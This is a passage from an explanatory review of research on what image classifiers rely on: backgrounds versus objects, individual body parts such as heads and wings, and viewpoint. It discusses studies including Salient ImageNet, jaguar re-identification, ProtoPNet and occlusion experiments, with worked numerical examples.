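| Network | Unaltered | Noise outside the core region | Noise on the core region |
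|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 91.0% | 79.7% | 42.2% |
| ResNet18 | 85.4% | 78.7% | 48.2% |
| ResNet50 | 92.2% | 84.5% | 57.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.2% | 91.2% | 82.3% |

The ResNet50 lost 34.6 points with noise on the core region and 7.8 with noise elsewhere. VGG-19, the network in the study most closely related to VGG-F, lost 48.9 and 11.4. Averaged over many classes, these networks clearly depend more on the object than on its surroundings. The background still matters, though, and the average can hide exceptions like the drake.

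The accuracies on unaltered images are high because the test images come from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably been trained on them. The enlarged masks also bias the test towards finding reliance on the object, because they extend up to 30 pixels beyond it in every direction. This hardly matters for a jaguar that fills a 224-pixel image, but a bird 40 pixels wide could get a "core" region 100 pixels wide, about five sixths of it background. For small animals, the test may therefore count reliance on nearby leaves or water as reliance on the animal.

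EfficientNet-B4 became more accurate with noise on the background. The noise may have hidden other objects that misled the network. It may also have made the animal easier to locate, since only the part of the picture containing the animal was clean.

### Whether a robust network is a fair guide

All the features in Salient ImageNet come from one adversarially trained network, and they are useful for studying ordinary networks only if the two kinds rely on similar things. Singla and colleagues compare networks with a measure called relative core sensitivity. If C is the accuracy with noise outside the core region, S the accuracy with noise on it, and a their average, then

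RCS = (C − S) / (2 · min(a, 1 − a))

The denominator, the largest gap a network with the same average could have, is meant to correct for general resistance to noise. For the ResNet50, the gap is 26.9 points out of a possible 57.9, which gives 0.46.

Adversarial training lowered the average for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38, so the robust networks were relatively more sensitive to the background. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) had found the same in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds, Backgrounds, and Visual Attributes*, using about 5,000 images from 20 classes in ten broad groups. Unlike Singla and colleagues, who left their networks unchanged, they had to retrain the networks for those groups, which could have changed what the networks relied on.

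The average conceals a difference between weak and strong adversarial training. Below, the radius is the size of the changes to the training images:

| Network | RCS | Drop, noise outside the core region | Drop, noise on the core region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ordinary | 0.42 | 6.7 | 37.2 |
| ResNet18, radius 1 | 0.42 | 11.1 | 47.4 |
| ResNet18, radius 3 | 0.31 | 8.0 | 32.8 |
| ResNet50, ordinary | 0.46 | 7.8 | 34.6 |
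| ResNet50, radius 1 | 0.48 | 7.1 | 35.5 |
| ResNet50, radius 3 | 0.31 | 5.1 | 25.7 |

The whole decline comes from the networks trained with radius 3. Unfortunately, Singla and Feizi also used that radius for the network in which they found their features.

In absolute terms, however, the robust ResNet50 was less sensitive to background noise than the ordinary version, dropping 5.1 points against 7.8. Dividing the background drop by the object drop gives 0.20 for the robust version and 0.22 for the ordinary one, so by this simpler measure the robust version relies slightly less on the background. For ResNet18, the same ratio rises from 0.18 for the ordinary version to 0.24 for the robust one. So whether adversarial training shifts reliance towards the background depends partly on how one corrects for resistance to noise.

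*Spuriosity Rankings* (Moayeri, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses no noise. It scores each photograph by how strongly the image activates the spurious features of its class, so an otter in water scores higher than one on land. The score is the average of the features' activations, each measured in standard deviations from its mean for the class. The paper then compares accuracy on the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring validation images of each of the 357 classes.

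All 89 models tested were less accurate on the low-scoring images, by 10 to 30 points. Adversarially trained models did worse on these images than expected from their accuracy on the high-scoring ones. This is consistent with the noise results and doesn't depend on any correction for noise. But the two tests give different results for CLIP. CLIP's transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity of any group in the noise test, but CLIP did better than expected on photographs without the spurious cue.

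Models tend to struggle with the same classes, which is the best evidence that features carry over from one network to another. Moayeri and colleagues correlated the accuracy gaps of each pair of models across classes and found an average correlation of 0.69. The gaps also varied about three times as much between classes as between models. The researchers argue that reliance on spurious features depends far more on the training data than on the training method.

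A correlation of 0.69 means that about half the variation is not shared between networks, so a class with a large gap in one network may have a small gap in another. The correlation also can't reveal features missing from the robust network's list of top five features for each class, and the indigo bunting shows that these lists are incomplete. If an ordinary network relies on a fence that isn't on the list for a class, nobody would have ranked the photographs by fences.

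In 15.7% of classes, the gap was negative, meaning that models did worse when the cue was present. The car wheel is an extreme case, because a photograph that shows much of the car around the wheel looks like a photograph of a car. Of the spurious features, 63.8% were core for some other class, and such a cue can make the network more likely to predict that class.

Networks can also learn to depend less on spurious cues with little loss of accuracy. Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of five models on the 100 lowest-scoring training images per class, which brought the average gap below 5 points and lowered overall accuracy by 1 to 3 points. Singla and colleagues trained ResNet-50s from the start, adding noise to the non-core regions of images in some batches and penalizing sensitivity to those regions. Accuracy with a noisy background rose from 52.0% to 63.9%, while accuracy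 on clean images stayed about the same. So for most classes, the object seems to contain enough evidence to identify the class, even if ordinary training doesn't make the network use it.

### Matching a coat or a riverbank

*Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks can recognise individual jaguars, which differ in the arrangement of their rosettes. The results show how much information a network can get from the background, such as a riverbank, when the useful detail is in the coat. They don't show how a network tells a jaguar from a leopard, because all the animals are jaguars.

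The photographs come from the Pantanal, a wetland in Brazil. The training set has 1,895 images of 31 jaguars, and the test set has 371 images. The segmentation model SAM 3, given the prompt "jaguar", outlined the animal in each photograph. Nobody corrected the outlines by hand. The most common fault in the worst outlines was that vegetation had cut off part of the animal.

Rueda-Toicen and colleagues used the outlines to make two main versions of each test image. One keeps only the jaguar. In the other, an image generator replaces the jaguar with plausible scenery. They didn't just black out the jaguar because the jaguar-shaped hole would still reveal the animal's pose and how the photographer framed it.

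The network then compares each test image with the other 370 and ranks them by similarity. The score is mean average precision. If a jaguar has two other photographs and the network ranks them first and fourth, the precision is 1/1 at the first match and 2/4 at the second, for an average of 0.75. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues average these scores within each jaguar and then over all jaguars, so that often-photographed animals don't dominate. They divide the score for backgrounds alone by the score for jaguars alone:

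| Model | Training | Background score ÷ jaguar score |
|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | Wildlife photographs | 0.52 |
| HotSpotter with VLAD | None (hand-designed features) | 0.54 |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 0.90 |
| ResNet152 | ImageNet | 0.94 |
| ConvNeXtV2-Base | ImageNet | 1.00 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | ImageNet | 1.03 |
| I-JEPA (vision transformer) | ImageNet, without labels | 1.17 |

None of these models was trained further on the jaguars. For the ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, an empty riverbank was about as useful for identifying the individual as the jaguar itself. Newer designs did no better than ResNet50 on this test. MiewID-MSv2 and EfficientNetV2-M share an architecture, so the difference between 0.52 and 1.03 must come mostly from training. This fits Moayeri and colleagues' argument about data.

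A ratio near 1 can mean that a network ignores the coat when it sees the whole photograph, or that it is poor at both tasks. On full photographs, ResNet50 scored only 0.218, EfficientNetV2-M 0.200, and the best untuned model 0.303. Training on ImageNet doesn't involve telling one jaguar from another. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues also trained models on cut-out jaguars, and the best of these scored 0.557 on full photographs, so the animals evidently contain much more information than the untuned networks used.

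The backgrounds may also be unusually informative. Rueda-Toicen and colleagues removed near-duplicates by comparing the cut-out animals, so two photographs of one jaguar on the same bank could both remain if its pose had changed. Even HotSpotter, which involves no learning, scored about half as well on backgrounds as on jaguars. Species are less closely tied to particular places than individual animals are, but the background could still help a network tell them apart. Wild jaguars and leopards live on different continents, though a jaguar and a leopard in neighbouring zoo enclosures might have the same concrete behind them.

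A second test flips the cut-out jaguar from left to right. A jaguar's two flanks have different rosettes, so the mirror image shows a coat that no jaguar has. The similarity between a photograph and its mirror image was 0.958 out of 1 for ResNet50, 0.985 for ConvNeXtV2 and 0.752 for MiewID-MSv2. Across 15 models, this similarity had no clear relationship with the background ratio (rank correlation 0.31, p = 0.27). A network can apparently rely little on the background and still be insensitive to the exact layout of the rosettes.

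### What each intervention adds to the picture

Every way of altering the background also introduces something that the network could respond to, and each calls for its own control:

| Intervention | Unwanted effect | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Black out the background | A sharp outline on a surface unlike any training photograph | Compare several plain colours |
| Black out the animal | A hole with the animal's shape | Fill the hole, or use a plain rectangle |
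| Fill the hole with generated scenery | Invented details, and perhaps leftover shadows or reflections | Fill an equal area elsewhere in the photograph |
| Add noise to one region | Grain that may itself affect the answer, and more of it in larger regions | Add the same noise to an equal area |
| Swap the background | Cut edges, and light or scale that doesn't match | Use a background from the same class |
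| Choose natural photographs without the cue | Other differences, such as an unusual pose | Match the photographs for pose and size |
| Show the cue without the animal | The network must still name one of its classes | Count the same answer on unrelated scenes |

For a fine-grained pair, swapping backgrounds is probably the most useful test, because it keeps the animal intact and places it in the other class's usual setting. Suppose a jaguar photograph gives "jaguar" a lead of 5.0 over "leopard" in the raw scores. Pasting the animal into another jaguar's background lowers the lead to 4.2, and pasting it into a leopard's background lowers it to 2.2. Pasting alone therefore lowers the lead by 0.8, and the change of setting lowers it by another 2.0. Without the jaguar background as a control, we would have attributed the full drop of 2.8 to the change of setting.

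The experiment should also paste leopards onto jaguar backgrounds. If the river setting favours "jaguar", the lead of "leopard" over "jaguar" should shrink there. If the correct label's lead shrinks by the same amount for both animals on *any* new background, the pasting is more likely the cause. As in the tests on fur, results for close-ups and distant animals should be reported separately, here because a photo of a distant jaguar shows much more riverbank.

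## Testing reliance on body parts and viewpoint

Tests on the background treat the animal as a single region, so they can show that a network needs the cougar in the picture, but not whether it needs the cougar's nose and mouth. To find out, experimenters hide one part of the animal at a time. Viewpoint needs a different test because experimenters can't remove it from a photograph.

### A grey square over a Pomeranian

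Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a whole photograph, covering a different part each time, and ran each version through their ImageNet network. For each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable class, and the activation of the fifth-layer filter that had responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph.

One photograph shows a Pomeranian dog with a tennis ball. The network still predicted "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell considerably, and if the ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball".

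This shows that the face mattered, but not that it helped the network identify the breed. Here are some invented scores for the Pomeranian, the tennis ball and the keeshond, a larger relative of the Pomeranian:

| | Pomeranian | Keeshond | Tennis ball | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 9 | 6 | 7 | Pomeranian |
| Face covered | 6 | 3 | 7 | Tennis ball |
| Coat covered | 7.5 | 8 | 7 | Keeshond |

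Covering the face lowers the scores for both breeds by 3 points, so the Pomeranian's lead over the keeshond stays the same. Only covering the coat makes the network confuse the breeds. In the real experiment, the network predicted "keeshond" or "Pekinese" for some positions of the square, and those positions reveal more about fine-grained recognition than the ones where it predicted "tennis ball".

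The other two photographs show that the part of an image the strongest filter responds to isn't always the part that most affects the classification. In a picture of a car, the filter responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of "car wheel" depended most on the wheel. In a picture of an Afghan hound among other objects, the filter responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates the object and doesn't just use the surrounding scene. That is a fair conclusion for these three photographs, but it doesn't hold for every class, as the drake shows.

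Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, masked the pixels that most affected the class score in a photograph of a Persian cat. These pixels were the cat's head. The network classified the remaining fur as "Angora", which in ImageNet is a long-haired rabbit. The fluffy body that Oramas and colleagues recognised in an average image was therefore not enough for the network to identify a Persian, or even a cat, in this photograph.

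### Few filters detect parts

A network can depend on a cat's head without having a filter for heads. Gonzalez-Garcia, Modolo and Ferrari (2016), in *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how well filters detect parts, using outlines of 105 parts from 16 kinds of object. Their main network was an AlexNet trained first on ImageNet and then to detect objects.

They counted every peak in a filter's activation map as a detection of a part, and checked the detections against the outlines. The score, average precision, is high if a filter finds most instances of the part with few false alarms. They also made the task considerably easier for the filters by cropping each image to the object, training a regression to move and resize each detected region to fit the part, and searching for the best combination of filters in each layer.

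Even with this help, only 34 of the 105 parts scored above 30%, the level they required for a reasonably reliable detector. For cats, the best combinations scored:

| Cat part | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 16.8% | 36.6% | 59.1% |
| Ear | 2.5% | 10.6% | 20.3% |
| Tail | 1.0% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| Eye | 0.6% | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| Paw | 0.7% | 3.1% | 3.4% |

Only the head passes. Larger parts generally scored higher (correlation 0.7), so a mark as small as the cheetah's tear line may score poorly. But this network had to tell cats from cows and buses, and one trained on 13 kinds of cat might well develop detectors for smaller details. The training task does seem to affect scores. The mean fifth-layer score was 23.2% for an AlexNet trained only to classify ImageNet images and 18.1% for one trained to recognise scenes.

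These measurements also support the suggestion by Oramas and colleagues that coarse, enlarged activation maps make filters look more like part detectors than they are. The best single fifth-layer filter for each part had a mean score of 19.0% with the regression but only 6.1% without it. A fifth-layer receptive field covers most of the object, so without the regression it could match only large parts such as a bird's torso. Even the 19.0% may overstate how well the filters detect parts, because a filter that always responds just above the eye could count as an eye detector once the regression has learned the offset.

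### The filters that affect the answer

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also asked two expert annotators to look at each fifth-layer filter's ten strongest responses for each class. A filter counted as responding to something specific if at least seven of the ten showed the same thing. The researchers then ablated each filter and measured the average drop in the class score. On average, about nine of the 256 filters had a clear effect on a given class.

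| What the filter responds to | All filters | Filters with a clear effect on the class |
|---|---|---|
| A part | 7% | 40% |
| Background | 3% | 4% |
| Something else, such as a colour, a texture or a piece of a part | 10% | 30% |
| Nothing the annotators could identify | 78% | 18% |

(The columns don't add up to 100%, presumably because annotators could also answer "not sure".)

Removing the roughly nine influential filters lowered the average class score of 69.2 by 48.6 points, and removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. So most filters don't detect parts, but the few that matter most to a class often do. The μ-lasso also selects features tied to a class, so its average images should show more noses and heads than a random sample of filters would.

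The annotators saw only the strongest responses, which made their task easier than the detection test. They found filters for 59 of the 105 parts, compared with 34 in the detection test, which also counted missed parts and false alarms. Average images have the same weakness because they are also made from only the strongest responses.

The annotators also found a filter that responds to wheels on cars, legs on cows and paws on cats. Someone who looked only at its average image for a cat class would call it a paw detector.

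Finally, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues blacked out parts of the photographs. Blacking out the head lowered the network's score a lot for cats, and blacking out the wing lowered it for birds. They suggest that cats' heads matter partly because people often photograph pets in close-up, with the body out of view. Size is another likely reason, since the drop in score was strongly correlated with the size of the part (0.87). A fair comparison of a head with a tail would also black out an equally large area elsewhere on the animal. The test measured the score for "cat", so it can't show whether the head helps the network tell jaguars from leopards, whose rosettes are on the body.

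### Erasing the head of a bird, then its tail

Bird species make a better test because most birds have the same parts and differ only in how those parts look. The usual dataset, CUB-200-2011, has about 12,000 photographs of 200 species.

Bargal, Zunino and colleagues (2019), in *Guided Zoom*, examined what a network uses once its best evidence is removed. They drew a heatmap for the correct species, covered the brightest spot with a black square 85 pixels wide in a 448-pixel-wide image, and drew the heatmap again. In their example, the brightest spot moved from the bird's head to its tail and then to its right wing.

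A network may therefore rely on the head in an ordinary photograph and still recognise the bird from its tail when the head is hidden. Covering one part at a time can miss that reliance, just as ablating one of two rosette filters can. But Bargal and colleagues kept a new patch only if the network still classified the training image correctly after the previous patch was erased, so their patches can't show how often the network needs the head.

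They also trained a second network on the patches and used it to check the first network's most likely answers. This raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 on the 200 species from 82.3% to 85.4%. Close-ups of parts seem to contain details that help separate species the network confuses, although some of the gain may come from adding a second network.

### Matching a woodpecker to stored patches

Some networks compare parts by design. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing patches of its photograph with patches from the training images. Its convolutional layers turn the photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with a list of numbers at each position. For each species, ProtoPNet also stores ten such lists, called prototypes. It compares a photograph with a prototype as follows:

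1. Compute the squared distance d² between the prototype and the list at each of the 49 positions.
2. Convert each distance into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant.
3. Keep the highest of the 49 similarities.
4. Multiply it by a weight and add the result to the score of each species.

Training pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. The method then replaces each prototype with the closest feature vector from a real training image of that species, so each prototype corresponds to a patch of a photograph that people can look at.

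In one example, ProtoPNet compares a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker with that species' prototypes. The bird's head matches a stored head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matches a stored wing with a similarity of 4.392. If both weights are 1, their starting value, these matches add about 10.9 to the woodpecker's score. Because similarity is calculated with a logarithm, the distances differ proportionally more than the similarities. Ignoring ε, the head is about 0.039 from its prototype and the wing is about 0.112 from its own, nearly three times as far.

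To identify a fine-grained class correctly, the network has to score it higher than similar species. In one example, the head of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity of 3.954 to a stored clay-coloured sparrow head and 1.447 to a stored Brewer's sparrow head, so the head favours the correct class.

On photographs cropped to the bird, ProtoPNets based on six different networks were 76.1% to 80.2% accurate. Those based on VGG-16 and VGG-19 were more accurate than the ordinary versions of the same networks, and the other four were at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate. Matching patches is therefore enough to identify most of the species. An ordinary VGG-16 may not identify birds this way, though, because Chen and colleagues built patch matching into ProtoPNet.

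The patches may also be less local than they look. Each position in the grid corresponds to a square 32 pixels wide, but in VGG-16 its receptive field covers most of the image. The list of numbers for the "head" can therefore include information about the wing or the branch beneath the bird.

### A head that matches a stomach

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested whether patches that ProtoPNet treats as similar also look similar to people. They trained three ProtoPNets on the same bird species and ran two experiments.

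In the first experiment, they added noise too faint for a person to notice, calculated to shift a prototype's best match to another part of the bird. In one example, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head before the noise was added, but afterward matched its stomach even more closely. The network still classified the bird correctly. Ordinary photographs don't contain such noise, so the experiment shows that these mismatches are possible but doesn't measure how often they occur.

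The second experiment is more realistic. Before training, Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the images of 100 randomly chosen species as JPEG files and left those of the other 100 unchanged. The compression is hard for people to see. After training, they compared compressed and uncompressed versions of test images from the compressed species. Similarity to the best-matching prototype was much lower for the uncompressed versions, and accuracy was lower too.

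So the networks had learned to use compression artifacts, even though the explanation still showed part of a bird. This spurious feature lies on the animal itself, so hiding the background would not remove it. Something similar could happen with ImageNet if many photographs of one species came from the same website.

Hoffmann and colleagues found that adversarial training and more varied training images made the matches more robust but lowered accuracy somewhat. They don't dispute that prototypes are useful in general.

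Even when a match means what it seems to, it may be only a small part of the reason for a prediction. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) looks for explanations that logically guarantee the prediction. It finds that the usual explanations can be misleading and that current prototype networks need many components to give such a guarantee. Showing that the woodpecker's head and wing match stored patches doesn't rule out a better overall match with another species.

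### Several views of one class

The average images for the hen, robin and magpie show different viewpoints. Two older studies examined how a network represents a class whose photographs vary this much.

Wei and colleagues grouped images of a class by their activations in one of the fully connected layers of a network much like AlexNet. They then synthesised a picture for each group using only the units that were active for it. The pictures differed in pose, scale or colour, depending on the class. Switching off random halves of the units also changed the pose or layout in the synthetic picture, more than starting from different random pixels did. This suggests that different sets of units carry information about different poses, but the evidence is example pictures, not measurements of accuracy.

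In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped the roughly 1,300 training images of a class into ten clusters, based on each image's activations in a fully connected layer. They averaged the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster and used each average as the starting point for a synthetic image of the class. For "convertible", this produced separate front and rear views, as well as cars of different colours.

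The method always returns ten clusters, even for a class with no natural groups, and the starting image influences the result. The separate views therefore don't prove that the network has a separate feature for each view.

Nguyen and colleagues found that single units inside the network also respond to several types of image, especially in the higher layers. A magpie unit in a fully connected layer could respond to both front and side views. Its average image would then blend the two or show only the more common one. Clustering the top 100 photographs and averaging each cluster separately would help. Nguyen and colleagues tried averaging 1, 15, 50, 100 and 200 images per cluster, and 15 gave the best starting points.

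### Removing a feature and comparing poses

If a feature is specific to one viewpoint, ablating it should hurt accuracy on photographs from that viewpoint and leave the others mostly unaffected. Suppose that 35 of the 50 magpie validation images show the bird in profile and 15 show it facing the camera. One feature's average image shows a profile and another's shows a front view. The number of correct answers might be:

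| Feature removed | Profile (35 images) | Facing the camera (15 images) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 |
| "Profile" feature | 18 | 12 |
| "Front view" feature | 29 | 5 |

After the "profile" feature is removed, the network misclassifies 12 of the 30 profile photographs it had classified correctly, but none of the 12 front-view photographs it had classified correctly. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). If the network had misclassified only four of the profile photographs and none of the front-view ones, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.3). Single features often have effects that small, so a real test would probably need several hundred photographs per class that the network had not trained on.

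Both ablations are necessary. If the network were already less confident about profile photographs, removing almost any useful feature would cause more errors on them. In the example, removing the "front view" feature has the opposite effect, which rules out this explanation. The experimenter should also ablate comparable random filters and record how much the magpie's lead over the next-highest class shrinks, since this can reveal damage that doesn't change the predicted class.

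People should sort the photographs by pose before they see any of the network's answers. Birds facing left can probably share a group with birds facing right, because networks often train on mirrored copies of their images, as Zeiler and Fergus's did. In the jaguar re-identification study, a ResNet50 also hardly distinguished a photograph from its mirror image.

Even if a feature clearly matters more in front views of a robin, it may be responding to the red breast rather than to the viewpoint. Hiding the breast in those views would help tell these possibilities apart. If the feature still responded strongly, it would probably depend on something else about the view.

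Oramas and colleagues didn't run this test on the hen, robin or magpie, since their ablations didn't separate the photographs by pose. It is unclear whether anyone else has.

### Unusual poses and rotated objects

Alcorn and colleagues changed the poses of familiar objects without altering the network, and reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) that strange poses easily fool neural networks. This suggests that networks learn the views common in their training photographs, but it doesn't show whether they have a separate feature for each view.

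Recent work mostly studies foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of images for use in many tasks. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024), for example, analyses viewpoints at which their features become unstable.

*Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) tests whether models can outline objects in new views after seeing reference views. Performance typically falls as the new view moves further from the reference views. DINOv3, DINOv2, DINO and CLIP do best at every level of difficulty, while SigLIP2 and especially TIPS get much worse at extreme angles. The size of the drop also depends on the object. A very thin object was among the harder cases, and a bird's legs or a magpie's long tail could be hard for the same reason. But outlining an object is a different task from naming its species, so these results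 don't measure how much accuracy a classifier loses when a bird is rotated.

*PoseBench* (2026) tests whether a model's features contain information about pose. It gives the model a picture of an object and checks whether the most similar stored views show the object from the same angle. The objects include toys, household goods and industrial parts without surface texture. A model that does well must represent pose in some form, but it might not use pose to classify the object.

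For the bird classes, the most direct experiment would be to render a 3D model of a magpie from every angle, with the same light, size and background, and test the network on the images. FunnyBirds already renders its invented birds from many viewpoints, though without realistic plumage. If accuracy fell at angles that are rare in the training photographs, the experimenter could retrain the network with more photographs from those angles. If accuracy then recovered, that would suggest the network had seen too few such views. If it stayed low, a more likely explanation would be that those angles hide the markings that identify the species.
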